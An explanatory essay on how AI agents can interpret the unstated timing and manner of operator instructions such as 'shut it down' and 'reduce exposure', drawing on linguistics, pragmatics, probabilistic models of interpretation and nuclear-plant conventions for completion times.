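# How AI agents should resolve unclear timing and manner in operator instructions

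## What an instruction leaves open about time and manner

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, sending messages or placing orders. Its operator is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. Operators tend to write to agents as they would to a colleague, in short commands that name little more than an action and its object. Such commands often leave out timing (when the action starts, how fast it goes, how long it lasts, when it must end) and manner (the method, how far the action goes, the state it leaves behind, whether anyone can undo it). The agent has to fill in these details because every action happens at a particular time and in a particular way.

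Suppose the operator of a payments service, the software that moves money from customers to shops, writes "shut it down", and "it" plainly means the service. The agent could do any of the following:

- kill every process at once, so that payments under way fail or stop halfway;
- refuse new payments, let those under way finish, and then stop;
- leave the service running until traffic falls at night, and stop it then;
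- stop it for an hour while staff look into a fault, with everything in place for a restart;
- close it for good, deleting the servers and cancelling the access keys.

A fund manager who tells an agent to "reduce exposure", meaning the amount a portfolio stands to lose if prices move against it, leaves at least as much room. The agent could:

- sell part of every holding immediately, at whatever price the market offers;
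- sell the same amount in small orders over a week, so as not to push the price down;
- sell nothing and buy a hedge, a contract that gains when the holdings lose;
- make no new purchases and let existing contracts run out;
- sell everything and hold cash.

Each of these is a reading, meaning a complete interpretation of the instruction that specifies both timing and manner. A competent person might mean any of them, and acting on the wrong one can have serious consequences. If the operator wanted a server off for only an hour, an agent that deletes it can't turn it back on. Selling over a week leaves the fund exposed to a crash on the second day, while selling at once may lock in a loss that a hedge would have avoided.

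### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

In everyday English, people call all of this ambiguity. Philosophers and linguists use the word more narrowly, which is useful because each kind of unclarity has to be resolved differently.

An expression is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "bat" does, and vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bald" as an example of vagueness. For timing, the vague words that matter are "soon", "shortly" and "gradually". *TRAVELER* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about time, describes a survey in which English speakers rated how well a word such as "recently" fitted an event a given time ago. How well a word fits also depends on the kind of event. People say "I just celebrated my birthday" a few days afterwards but would hardly say it after some months. *A Factorized Probabilistic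 Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) therefore gives each adverb one fixed probability distribution and lets the properties of the event change how it applies. Both works deal with words about the past, but "soon" presumably behaves in the same way, meaning minutes if a fraud is in progress and perhaps months if the company is retiring an old product.

An instruction is underspecified when it omits information that the action needs, even if every word is clear. Someone who is going to visit "my aunt" has not said whether she is a mother's or a father's sister, yet "aunt" has only one meaning. The Stanford entry also describes a customer who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. Raw meat would annoy the customer in a restaurant but is what the customer wants from a butcher. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*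 (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request to an agent as underspecified when the words and the available context together do not determine one sequence of actions. By this definition, the butcher's customer has given a complete order. An agent should worry about the gaps that remain after it has considered the setting.

"Shut it down" and "reduce exposure" are mainly underspecified. A University of Colorado inventory of verb senses, *shut v*, puts an owner who shuts down a factory and a computer that won't shut down under a single sense. Reporters have used the phrase for futures exchanges that closed for thirty minutes, a Ford truck plant that closed for a week, and a Los Angeles newspaper that closed permanently. The verb has the same meaning in each case, although the length of the closure differs. "Exposure" is also ambiguous unless the manager specifies which measure to use, because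 traders measure it both gross (all positions added up) and net (after positions that cancel out). Operators tend to introduce vagueness when they try to help by adding "soon" or "substantially".

An operator can fix an ambiguous word by choosing a different word and a vague one by giving a number, but neither change supplies information the instruction omits. Replacing "shut it down" with "deactivate the service" still leaves the time unspecified. The boundaries between these categories are disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, since one vague expression corresponds to many others, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having several meanings from having several acceptable ways of being more precise.

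### Why grammar lets a speaker omit both

The philosopher Donald Davidson offered an explanation in 1967, and *Events and Argument Structure* (Wellwood, 2026) reviews the sixty years of work that followed. Davidson was interested in an inference that every speaker accepts. If Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen at midnight, then Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen, and Jones buttered the toast. But if "buttered" simply relates the things the sentence mentions, the longest sentence contains a relation among four things and the shortest a relation between two, and no rule of logic leads from the first relation to the second.

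Davidson's answer was that action sentences tacitly concern an event:

∃e [Butter(e, Jones, toast) & In(e, kitchen) & At(e, midnight)]

In words, there is an event *e* that is a buttering of the toast by Jones, and *e* was in the kitchen, and *e* was at midnight. Place and time are separate statements about the event, joined by "and". Dropping one of several true statements joined by "and" leaves the rest true, so the shorter sentences follow logically from the full one.

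On a rival view, "Jones buttered the toast" is short for saying that Jones buttered it somewhere, with something, at some time. Davidson doubted this because nobody could say how many unstated details each verb would need. A speaker who has given the room, the knife and the hour can still add that Jones did it by holding the toast between the toes of one foot. Davidson conceded that this argument was not conclusive.

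A command is neither true nor false, but the analysis carries over to what would count as obeying it. "Shut down the service" calls for some event that is a shutting-down of the service by the agent:

∃e [ShutDown(e) & Agent(e, the agent) & Patient(e, the service)]

Killing the processes now would be such an event, and so would deleting the servers next month. Every reading on the list satisfies the formula, so an agent cannot find the right one by checking more carefully that its action fits the words.

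Dictionaries of verb structure follow the same division. FrameNet is a database of the situations that words describe and the roles within them. Its *Glossary* calls a role "core" if it is essential to the meaning, and expressions of time, place and manner are generally not core. The linguist Charles Fillmore notes exceptions in *Border Conflicts*, including "reside" and "elapse". "Shut down" follows the general pattern. Its entry in PropBank, another such database (*shut v*), has numbered roles for an agent, a thing ending and an instrument, and treats the point at which the thing ends as a modifier.

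The amount of a reduction is more closely tied to the verb "reduce" than the time is, but a speaker can omit it too. FrameNet distinguishes three kinds of missing role. In the first, the grammar allows or requires the omission, as when the command "reduce exposure" does not name the agent. In the second, the listener is expected to know what is missing, such as which charity received the money in "Stephanie contributed $20." In the third, the listener cannot recover what is missing, such as the topic in "Bob and Sue would argue all day." The wording of "reduce exposure" does not show whether the missing amount is of the second or third kind. The manager may have a figure in mind from the morning's meeting, or may have none.

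### The parts of timing and manner

Timing and manner each break down into parts that an operator can state, or omit, separately.

| Part | What it settles | "Shut it down" | "Reduce exposure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | When the action begins | Now, or when traffic is low | At once, or after the next earnings report |
| Pace | How fast it goes | All servers together, or one by one | One large order, or many small ones |
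| Duration | How long the action or its result lasts | An hour, or for good | Until an election is over, or as lasting policy |
| Deadline | The latest time by which it must be over | Before the nightly settlement run | Before the market closes on Friday |
| Stopping condition | What event or value ends the action | The last payment under way has cleared | Exposure has fallen to a stated figure |
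| Method | The means | Kill processes, or refuse new payments and wait | Sell, hedge, or let contracts run out |
| Extent | How far the action goes | One region, or every region | By a tenth, by half, or to zero |
| End state | The condition it leaves behind | Stopped but restartable, or removed | Cash, or the same holdings plus a hedge |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo it, and at what cost | A restart takes minutes; deleted data may be lost | Buying back costs fees and perhaps a higher price |

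Sometimes the verb phrase in an instruction specifies when to stop. Linguists call a phrase telic if its meaning includes an end, and Wellwood illustrates the difference with running. "Ann was running in the park" implies that she ran in the park, but "Ann was running *to* the park" doesn't imply that she ran to the park, because she may never have arrived. "Shut down the service" is like running to the park, since an agent that was shutting the service down when its connection failed has not shut it down. "Reduce exposure" is like running in the park, since the agent has already reduced exposure after selling a single share, and the phrase doesn't specify when to stop. "Reduce exposure to two million dollars" adds an end, as "to the park" does.

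A deadline can leave unclear whether an action must be started or completed by then. Sirhan shot Robert Kennedy just after midnight on 5 June 1968, and Kennedy died about a day later. It sounds wrong to say that the killing happened just after midnight, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson concluded, in Wellwood's account, that a killing has both the act and the death as parts. Shutting down a service likewise includes both an act and its result. An agent told to shut the service down by six might give the command at six or have the last server off by six. If payments take twenty minutes to clear, only the second meets a strict deadline.

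Words for pace are just as unclear, because their meaning depends on the action they describe. Davidson imagined someone who crossed the Channel in fifteen hours, which is slow for a crossing but fast for a swim. Two days is quick for selling a large holding in small orders but very slow for escaping a crash.

People interpret even plain time words differently. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a qualitative study of how people understand home-automation rules such as "when this happens, do that," found that participants took "as long as" to stress the end of an action and "as soon as" to fix its start. They disagreed about "when." One took it to mean the moment someone starts talking, while another thought "when it rains" described something that goes on for a while. An operator who writes "shut it down when the market is closed" may want the agent to shut the service down once at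 closing time or to keep it off all night.

### A survey of procedure verbs

Technical writers have tried to make instructions safer by restricting the verbs they use. Matzen (2009), in *A Study of Potential Sources of Linguistic Ambiguity in Written Work Instructions*, tested the recommended words at Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US nuclear weapons complex. Earlier reports had found that failures to follow procedures were the leading cause of reportable occurrences at the Pantex weapons plant, and that ambiguous wording was one of several reasons for those failures.

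Matzen took 110 verbs from two official writers' guides and asked technicians to use each in a sentence, in the first context that came to mind. The six who replied used twenty-five of the words only as verbs and in only one sense, including "reduce", which appeared in six sentences. Another twenty-five words had several technical meanings that were unrelated or only loosely related. "Hold" appeared as a verb in seven sentences with five senses, including gripping an object and keeping an electric charge, and as a noun it meant waiting. "Isolate" could mean disconnecting equipment electrically, finding the cause of a problem or sorting parts into groups. The technicians used "secure" for latches, computers and glued joints, and "release" for levers, gas and parts for a job. The list did not include "shut down", but it did include "stop", the nearest word, which always meant halting an action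 when used as a verb.

Six respondents are very few, as Matzen acknowledges, but the small number weakens some of the findings more than others. The six used "hold" in five senses, which is enough to show that the word is risky. Their agreement on one sense of "reduce" shows much less, because if one technician in ten would use a different sense, six independent sentences would miss it 53 per cent of the time. The Colorado inventory's *reduce-v; 6 Senses* lists six senses for general English, including "simplify", so the technicians' agreement probably comes partly from their trade.

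A larger survey might well move some words from one group to another, but a verb with one sense could still leave timing and manner open, which the survey was not designed to measure. One of the two guides defines "reduce" as decreasing a variable to meet a procedure requirement. That definition works if a procedure states the requirement. In a chat message to a trading agent, "reduce" has the same sense, but there may be no requirement to meet.

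The companion report, Sandia National Laboratories' *Recommendations for reducing ambiguity in written procedures*, proposes better word lists, a review of each new procedure and reading-time tests. A review might catch a missing deadline if the reviewer thinks to look for one. Reading-time tests seem less promising, since a missing time doesn't slow the reader down.

### What differs for an AI agent

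Commands like these mostly cause no trouble between people who work together, partly because people are slow. An engineer who misreads the instruction and starts to shut down the payments service has to log in first and may mention it to a colleague, so the manager has a few minutes to say "not yet". An agent can issue the same command within seconds of reading the message. Agents' tool calls can transfer money, send emails or change files, sometimes irreversibly and without the user noticing straight away, as She and colleagues point out.

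An agent may lack knowledge that an engineer picks up over years in the job, such as that salaries go out on the last Friday of the month. In one example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request and says no more, and the agent pays the overdue tickets. It could also have rejected the request, notified the user or asked for confirmation, and it had no information that favored paying. Agents can, however, search logs, calendars and old messages faster than any engineer, provided they have access and look.

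An agent may work for hours with nobody available to answer its questions. A question it sends at two in the morning might go unanswered until nine, while a faulty service keeps charging customers twice or the market keeps falling. An agent that stops to ask is, for the moment, acting as if the instruction meant "not yet".

An agent can respond to an unclear instruction in several ways, and it can combine them. It can choose a reading and act on it. It can take a holding step, a limited and reversible action that contains harm while it works out the right reading, such as refusing new payments but keeping the servers running, or pausing purchases without selling anything. It can ask the operator to clarify. Or it can tell the operator which reading it has adopted and which others it considered, so that the operator can object. The choice depends on how likely each reading is and how bad a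 mistake would be.

An agent cannot practically ask about every detail an instruction leaves open. She and her colleagues recommend that an agent seek clarification or defer action when a request is underspecified. But an agent that waited until the words and context fixed a single sequence of actions would hardly ever start, because on Davidson's analysis there are indefinitely many things to add about any event, and no operator will state them all. Most omissions are harmless. The operator of the payments service, for example, does not care which of two identical servers the agent shuts down first. The agent should attend to a gap when different readings would lead to results that differ in ways the operator cares about.

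## How listeners fill in unstated timing and manner

To tell which gaps matter, an agent needs to infer what the operator probably meant. People make such inferences all the time, mostly without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of someone who asks "Could you close the door?" The hearer usually closes the door instead of answering "yes". The question is about an ability and mentions no time, but the hearer takes it as a request to act immediately.

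Someone asked to close a door within reach can act at once, and will hear within seconds if it was the wrong door. If the question is "Could you close the office on Friday?", the hearer can only say yes for now, and the two people may not discover until Friday that they had different hours in mind.

### What the listener assumes about the speaker

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the standard account of these inferences, which he had first presented in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He starts from the idea that people who talk to each other are usually cooperating, so each can expect the other to say what the exchange needs at that stage. He calls this the Cooperative Principle, and sorts the more specific expectations, or maxims, into four groups:

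- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

Speakers often seem to break a maxim while still cooperating. The hearer then looks for an unstated thought that would make the remark fit, and assumes the speaker meant to convey it. Grice called such a thought an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver with a stranded car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver infers that the passer-by thinks this.

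Grice wrote the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, though he admitted that this was too narrow because people also talk to direct what others do. He came closest to a rule for carrying out an instruction when he compared talk with practical work. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who is mixing ingredients doesn't want an oven cloth yet. A helper should also make clear what he is doing and do it "with reasonable dispatch", which amounts to a default for timing, although what counts as reasonable depends on the job.

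Suppose an alert shows that the payments service is charging customers twice, and two minutes later the operator writes "shut it down". An agent that followed Grice's general pattern could reason like this:

1. The operator has asked for the service to stop, and there is no reason to think the operator isn't cooperating.
2. A stop at midnight would leave customers paying twice all day, so the message makes little sense at this moment unless the operator wants the stop now.
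3. The operator knows that the agent can see the alert and can work this out.
4. The operator has done nothing to block the conclusion, such as adding "after the evening run".
5. So the operator means now.

The argument shows when to start but is much less useful for determining manner, because the same alert is compatible with cutting off payments halfway and with letting them finish.

For Grice, the hearer must be able to support an implicature with an argument of this kind, even if in practice the hearer grasps it at once. The argument draws on the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and general background knowledge. Both people must have all of this and know, or at least assume, that the other has it too. Step 3 depends on that last condition, so it fails if the operator doesn't know whether the agent receives alerts. The agent may then be right about the timing only by luck.

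Speakers can cancel implicatures. "Shut it down, but there's no rush" isn't a contradiction, and "shut it down" doesn't suggest urgency in a plan for next quarter. Implicatures can also be indefinite. Grice held that when several explanations would each make sense of a remark, the speaker has conveyed only that one or another of them is true. So an agent that reasons correctly may still end up with a short list of readings.

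Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less specific than the questioner needs, and the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the town and won't invent one. A fund manager who says "Reduce exposure" without giving a figure may well have none in mind for the same reason, so an agent shouldn't assume there is a number to work out.

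### What the listener knows about the activity

Much of what listeners add comes from knowing how people normally do things. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes and examines a passage in which the philosopher John Searle illustrates this with the verb "cut". Someone told to cut the grass who rushes out and stabs it with a knife has failed to obey the order, and so has someone told to cut the cake who runs over it with a lawnmower. In Searle's view, "cut" is unambiguous and literal in both orders. The hearer knows that people cut grass and cake differently, and that knowledge helps determine what counts as obeying.

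On Davidson's analysis, deleting the servers next month would still count as shutting down the service. Searle's examples suggest that an action can fit the verb and still not be what the speaker ordered. In one, a customer orders steak and fried potatoes at a restaurant, taking for granted that the waiter won't deliver the meal to the customer's house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into the customer's pockets. On Searle's view, these conditions are part of what the order literally requires, rather than something the customer hinted at. If Searle is right, an agent that deletes the payments service during a one-hour fault has disobeyed its instruction, and can't claim that it complied and merely missed a hint.

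Amelia Bedelia, a housekeeper in a series of American children's books, changes the towels by cutting them up. Sadovsky, in *Intentions and Truth*, contrasts a literalist, who holds that "Amelia changed the towels" is true, with a contextualist, who holds that it would be true only in an unusual setting that brought out that sense of "change". They disagree about where to draw the line between what someone says and what they mean, but in either case the employer has no usable towels.

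Recanati identifies three properties of these background assumptions. Every utterance depends on indefinitely many of them. Changing them changes what would satisfy the words. At a firm that sells strips of turf, for example, slicing the grass with a knife might be the right way to follow the instruction "cut the grass". And a speaker can't spell them all out, because each added phrase relies on further assumptions. An operator who adds "letting payments finish" to "shut it down gracefully" still assumes that a payment stuck for three days doesn't count, that "finish" includes failing with an error, and that the agent won't accept new payments while it waits.

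Searle had earlier proposed that whatever a speaker can mean, the speaker can in principle say. Recanati argues that this principle, taken at face value, conflicts with Searle's later work on background assumptions. Speakers also have a good reason to leave most of those assumptions unstated. The linguist Jerrold Katz, whom Recanati quotes, observed that relying on context lets people speak far more concisely.

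### Ordinary and unusual wording

The choice of words carries information as well, and some of it is regular enough for linguists to state as rules. Stephen Levinson proposed three in a book published in 2000. Green, in *Presumptive Meanings*, a review that shares the book's title, sets them out using a scene of coloured blocks:

- "What isn't said, isn't." If someone reports a blue pyramid on the red cube, there is no cone on it.
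- "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified." The pyramid is a normal one and rests directly on the cube.
- "What's said in an abnormal way, isn't normal." If someone reports that a blue cuboid block "is supported by" the cube, the block probably isn't a true cube, or isn't sitting squarely on top.

The second rule works because a speaker would have added detail if the typical case did not apply. Another review of the book, on the LINGUIST List, explains that "on" typically means direct contact, so a speaker who knew that the contact was indirect should have said so. Listeners should drop a conclusion drawn from any of the three rules if there is evidence against it. Where the rules conflict, Levinson ranks the first above the third and the third above the second.

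"Shut it down" is the plain phrase for stopping a service, so by the second rule it suggests the usual manner. For a payments company, that presumably means refusing new payments, letting pending ones clear and leaving everything ready to restart. "Kill it" is harsher, and engineers use it for ending a process without giving it time to clean up. "Bring it to a stop" is longer than necessary, so by the third rule it suggests something unusual, perhaps a gradual stop, one server at a time.

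The first rule helps an agent judge how far to go. A manager who wrote "reduce exposure" could as easily have written "sell everything", so the manager probably doesn't want everything sold. The rule is much less useful for timing. The operator who wrote "shut it down" didn't write "tonight" or "now", so the rule counts against both.

In 1984, the linguist Laurence Horn reduced this area to two opposing pressures, which *That's what she (could have) said* (Bergen, Goodman and Levy, 2012) gives as "Say as much as you can" and "Say no more than you must". Together they produce a division of labour in which speakers use short, common expressions for usual situations and long or rare ones for unusual situations. "I turned on the car" suggests a turn of the key. "I got the car to turn on" suggests something less routine, since otherwise the speaker would have used the shorter sentence.

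### Putting numbers on the inference

Rational Speech Acts models express this reasoning mathematically. In Bergen and colleagues' version, a listener works out what a speaker probably meant by imagining how the speaker chose the words, and the imagined speaker chooses words with a simple, literal listener in mind. In the notation, *m* is a meaning, *u* is an utterance, and P(*m*) is how likely the meaning was before anyone spoke. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1.

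Literal listener: L0(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) if *u* is true of *m*, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S1(*u* | *m*) ∝ [L0(*m* | *u*) × e^(−c(*u*))]^λ

Listener who considers the speaker: L2(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) × S1(*u* | *m*)

Here c(*u*) is the time and effort an utterance takes, and λ, often called rationality, measures how reliably the speaker picks the better wording.

Suppose an agent, before reading the message, assigns a probability of 0.8 to the operator wanting an orderly stop of the payments service and 0.2 to an abrupt one. The operator can write "shut it down", which fits both, or "kill it", which fits only the abrupt stop. The calculation puts no penalty on either wording and sets λ to 1.

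| Step | Orderly stop | Abrupt stop |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the message | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Literal listener, on "shut it down" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Literal listener, on "kill it" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that a speaker who wants this writes "shut it down" | 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0) = 1 | 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) = 1/6 |
| First row times fourth row | 0.800 | 0.033 |
| Scaled to add up to 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The literal listener learns nothing from "shut it down", because the phrase fits both an orderly and an abrupt stop. The second listener also considers what else the operator could have written. An operator who wanted an abrupt stop would have written "kill it" five times out of six, so this listener raises the probability of an orderly stop from 0.80 to 0.96.

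With these settings, hearing "shut it down" squares the probability the agent assigns to the abrupt stop. In the example, it falls from 0.2 to 0.04. If a fraud is in progress and the agent starts at 0.7, the same message lowers the probability only to 0.49, so the situation can easily matter more than the wording.

All of the gain comes from the gap between 1 and 1/6 in the fourth row. An operator in a hurry might type the first phrase that comes to mind, whichever kind of stop they want. Both entries in the row are then 1, and the probability of an orderly stop stays at 0.80. The same happens if "kill it" never occurs to the operator, or if they avoid it as too blunt for a company chat. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the operator had "kill it" in mind as an alternative, the second entry is about 0.58 and the probability of an orderly stop rises only to 0.87.

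Imprecision alone does less damage. As λ falls towards zero, the operator gets closer to choosing at random among the phrases that are true of what they want. "Kill it" isn't true of an orderly stop, so an operator choosing at random still writes "shut it down" every time they want an orderly stop, and half the time they want an abrupt one. This gives 0.89.

An operator's silence about timing is weak evidence of which time they meant. Suppose an agent initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to "now" and 0.4 to "tonight", and the operator could have added either word with no extra effort. The absence of "now" counts against "now", and the absence of "tonight" counts against "tonight". These effects nearly cancel out, so the probability of "now" rises only to 0.66. If "tonight" had been the only word the operator could add, the probability of "now" would have risen to 0.84.

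How readily people make such inferences is also uncertain. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing these models, points out that people automatically infer "not all" from "some", but don't automatically infer "not the circle" from "blue" in a puzzle about squares and a circle. A single fixed value of λ can't explain the difference. People don't routinely contrast "shut it down" with "kill it" as they do "some" with "all", so these instructions look more like the puzzle. An operator who says "shut it down" may not have expected anyone to draw a conclusion from the absence of "kill it".

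### Tests with invented symbols

Bergen and colleagues tested whether people reason this way when they have no language habits to rely on. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online played a game about an alien planet that held a pyramid and a cube. A speaker had to tell a partner which object they meant by sending either a triangle, which resembles the pyramid, or an alien symbol that resembled neither object. Listeners always took the symbol to mean the cube, reasoning that a speaker who meant the pyramid would have sent the triangle. Speakers who had to convey the cube always sent the symbol.

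Horn's division of labour is harder to derive. Suppose that "shut it down" and "bring it to a stop" can each describe either a usual or an unusual stop, and that the second phrase takes more effort. The literal listener treats them alike, so the speaker prefers the shorter phrase whatever the meaning, and the listener learns nothing from the longer one. Bergen and colleagues avoided this problem by letting both speaker and listener be unsure what the phrases mean. In one possible dictionary the longer phrase means only the usual stop, and in another it means only the unusual one, while the shorter phrase covers both.

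A speaker who has the first dictionary in mind and wants the usual stop gains little from the longer phrase, because a listener who hears the shorter one already assigns the usual stop a probability of 0.8. A speaker who has the second dictionary in mind and wants the unusual stop gains much more, because the shorter phrase gives that stop a probability of only 0.2. If the extra words halve a phrase's appeal, the first speaker uses the longer phrase about 38 per cent of the time and the second about 71 per cent. A listener who finds the two dictionaries equally likely and hears "bring it to a stop" therefore raises the probability of the unusual stop from 0.20 to about 0.32. The usual stop is still the better guess after this one round of mutual reasoning, but further rounds strengthen the effect.

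In the second experiment, 140 people played with three objects, which appeared 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and three meaningless messages, which cost the speaker nothing, one cent or two cents. Speakers tended to use the free message for the most common object and the most expensive message for the rarest, and listeners tended to interpret them that way. With one small exception, results in the first round were similar to those in later rounds, so the players hadn't simply learned the pattern while playing.

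In that game a word cost money, but ordinary speakers use extra words freely. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) reviews evidence that people routinely add words they don't need, saying "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would pick out the right one. Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much, because extra words might only waste time, though he saw that they could mislead hearers into looking for a point in them. An operator who writes "bring it to a stop" may want a gradual stop, or may just write that way. An agent would need to know how the operator usually writes before it could infer much from the longer phrase.

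### What people expect from time words

Even when an instruction mentions time, people add to it. In *Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions*, Sucker, Neubauer and Henrich (2024) wanted a robot to handle phrases such as "in about three minutes". They gave each instruction a satisfaction function, which rates every possible starting time from 0 (no satisfaction) to 1 (complete satisfaction). To learn the shape of these functions, they asked 32 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Bayreuth, to draw them. Each person drew a curve over the following hour for each of 14 instructions of the form "The assignment should start in ten minutes!" In the scenario, the robot or person was already busy with other work, so perfect punctuality was impossible.

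A trapezoid fitted most of the median curves well, with satisfaction rising, staying level and then falling as the start time got later. For "in ten minutes", the level part was around the ten-minute mark. For "before the next ten minutes", people were about equally satisfied with any start up to the limit, after which satisfaction dropped abruptly.

For "after ten minutes", median satisfaction peaked at ten minutes and then slowly declined, though individual curves differed widely. The researchers had expected it to stay high to the end of the hour, because a start at fifty minutes is also after ten minutes. People who say "after" evidently also want the task done fairly promptly, which is close to Grice's "reasonable dispatch". An agent told to reduce exposure after the market closes should probably not wait until next week.

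People tolerated larger deviations from the requested time when that time was further away. The spread of the median curve was about eight times as large for "in 30 minutes" as for "now". Part of this difference arises because nobody can start a task before receiving the instruction, so the curve for "now" has only a right-hand side. Still, people probably care less about a five-minute difference when the task is half an hour away.

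Sucker and colleagues use the functions to schedule several tasks. The robot looks for starting times that give the highest product of the satisfaction values, with no two tasks overlapping. Multiplying the values protects each task from neglect, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.09, while two scores of 0.5 have a product of 0.25, although both pairs add up to 1. An agent with several unclear deadlines could do the same, provided that satisfaction reflects what is at stake. The study named no particular task, so the curves can't show how fast satisfaction falls while customers are paying twice. The researchers also used "soon" as the approximate form of "now" in one instruction, but they left the study of words that name no time to future work.

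The people who drew the curves in this study were giving the instruction, so the study shows what instructors want, not what a listener would infer. The same is true of the trigger-rule study, *Language and Temporal Aspects*. Its 11 participants, all native Italian speakers with no programming experience, composed rules for 24 everyday situations. Each situation came with a ready-made action, such as "close the window immediately" or "keep the umbrella open". They chose a conjunction and a verb form for the trigger and explained their choices aloud.

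For instantaneous triggers, participants often reinforced "as soon as" with "starts to". For lasting ones, they preferred "while", often with the progressive ("it is raining"). They used "if" and "when" for both. The two conflicting readings of "when" described earlier came from the same participant, and another remarked, "I feel like I contradict myself." The rest of the rule, including the verb and the kind of action, usually settled the reading. For example, closing a window happens once, while keeping an umbrella open lasts as long as the rain.

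An operator's rule may lack that help. "If exposure goes above two million, reduce it" could call for one sale when the limit is first crossed or for sales whenever exposure is above it, because "reduce" fits both. "Keep exposure below two million" clearly has the second meaning. The study is small and is presented as a first step, but the difficulty it documents arose within single speakers. An agent therefore can't count on an operator to use "when" consistently, even if it has a long record of that operator's messages.

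### When operator and agent share too little

The inferences in this section need common ground, and an operator and an AI agent may have less of it than two colleagues. In Bergen's experiments, strangers succeeded with symbols they had never seen, but they had nearly everything the model requires except a shared language. The players had all received the same instructions and knew which objects and messages existed. In the second game, they also knew the cost of each message and how often each object came up.

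An operator and an agent can differ on any of those points. The agent may have read logs the operator hasn't seen, and the operator may have just come out of a meeting the agent doesn't know about. The agent's idea of a usual shutdown may come from text about thousands of companies, and this company may do it differently. People may also phrase instructions differently for software than for colleagues. An omission is more informative if they spell out more because they expect software to take them literally, and less informative if they write in clipped phrases, as many do to a search engine.

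The robotics study compared what people expect of robots and of other people, with mixed results. Half of the participants imagined a robot carrying out the task, and half imagined a person. For 12 of the 14 instructions, the robot group's drawn curves were broader, which suggests more tolerance. But when asked about an actor who started three minutes late, the robot group most often gave the lowest rating, while the person group most often gave a middling one. This difference in ratings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.267), and with 16 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

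Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat faulty instructions as failures of the cooperation that Grice described in their test of AI agents, *DRIFT-BENCH*. A missing detail violates his maxim of Quantity, an ambiguous phrase violates Manner, a false assumption violates Quality, and a goal that the agent can't work out from the words violates Relation. They took tasks that at least two of three models could solve with complete instructions, introduced such faults, and found that performance fell by about 40 per cent. Because they created the faults deliberately, the result doesn't show how often they occur in real operators' instructions.

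In the shutdown example, reasoning about alternatives can make an agent overconfident. The agent ends up 96 per cent sure of an orderly stop, but if this operator never writes "kill it", the true figure is still 80 per cent. The agent will then be wrong one time in five when it expects to be wrong one time in twenty-five. A literal-minded agent would choose the same reading and be wrong equally often, but its confidence would be accurate.

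An agent can sometimes check whether the operator had a clearer phrase available. If the company's chat history shows engineers writing "kill it" last month when they wanted everything off at once, the operator probably had that phrase available, and not using it makes an abrupt stop less likely. If nobody there has ever used it, the agent should leave the chance of an abrupt stop at one in five.

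## How written procedures and air traffic control fix timing

An operator and an agent who share little context can still agree on some of the missing details in advance. Nuclear plants and airlines do this because a misread instruction can kill people. Regulators define time words, procedure writers label each step by type, and the US aviation authority publishes a default for pilots to follow when a controller gives only an altitude. These conventions depend on both sides knowing the same rules, and 92 people died in 1974 after a crew and a controller relied on different ones.

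### Defining "immediately"

US nuclear plants run under technical specifications, which set operating limits and the actions staff must take when the plant is outside them. Each plant originally had its own version, and plant staff and inspectors interpreted the requirements in widely differing ways, according to the *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC began issuing standard specifications in the 1970s and an improved set in 1995. These print defined terms in capitals, so readers know there is a definition to look up, and include a section on how to read times.

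The NRC's *Completion Times*, in its version for a spent-fuel storage system, defines a completion time as the time allowed for finishing a required action. Unless the specification says otherwise, the clock starts when staff discover the problem, rather than when the fault occurred, which may be unknown, or when staff begin work, which they could delay.

Suppose a condition requires one action within 12 hours and another within 36. Both clocks start together, so staff who finish the first action in six hours have 30 hours left for the second. If another part covered by the same condition fails later, that normally doesn't start a new clock, though a note in the specification can give each component its own. If staff repair the fault, the condition ends and they can drop the remaining actions.

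When the completion time is "Immediately", staff should pursue the action "without delay and in a controlled manner". Other entries in the same column give a limit in hours, but "Immediately" sets no limit. Staff must start at once and not act recklessly. An operator who used this definition for "shut it down immediately" would be asking the agent to start at once without cutting payments off halfway. The agent would still need to know how long an orderly stop may take.

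Even a limit in hours can leave it unclear when staff must act. Some specifications tell staff to "verify" a fact within a set time. An NRC instructor asked whether staff who find within minutes that the fact is false must move to the next, stricter condition at once, or can use the remaining time to put things right. The NRC's *Verification of item within a specified Completion Time* (2020), a paper for a meeting with the industry, discusses this question.

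One of the instructor's examples gives staff 12 hours to verify that a battery cell isn't leaking. If they find a leak straight away and must treat the check as failed, they have 14 hours in total, two to restore the battery and then 12 to shut the reactor down (to a defined state called Mode 3). If they can use the first 12 hours as well, they have 26, which might be enough to replace the cell and avoid a shutdown.

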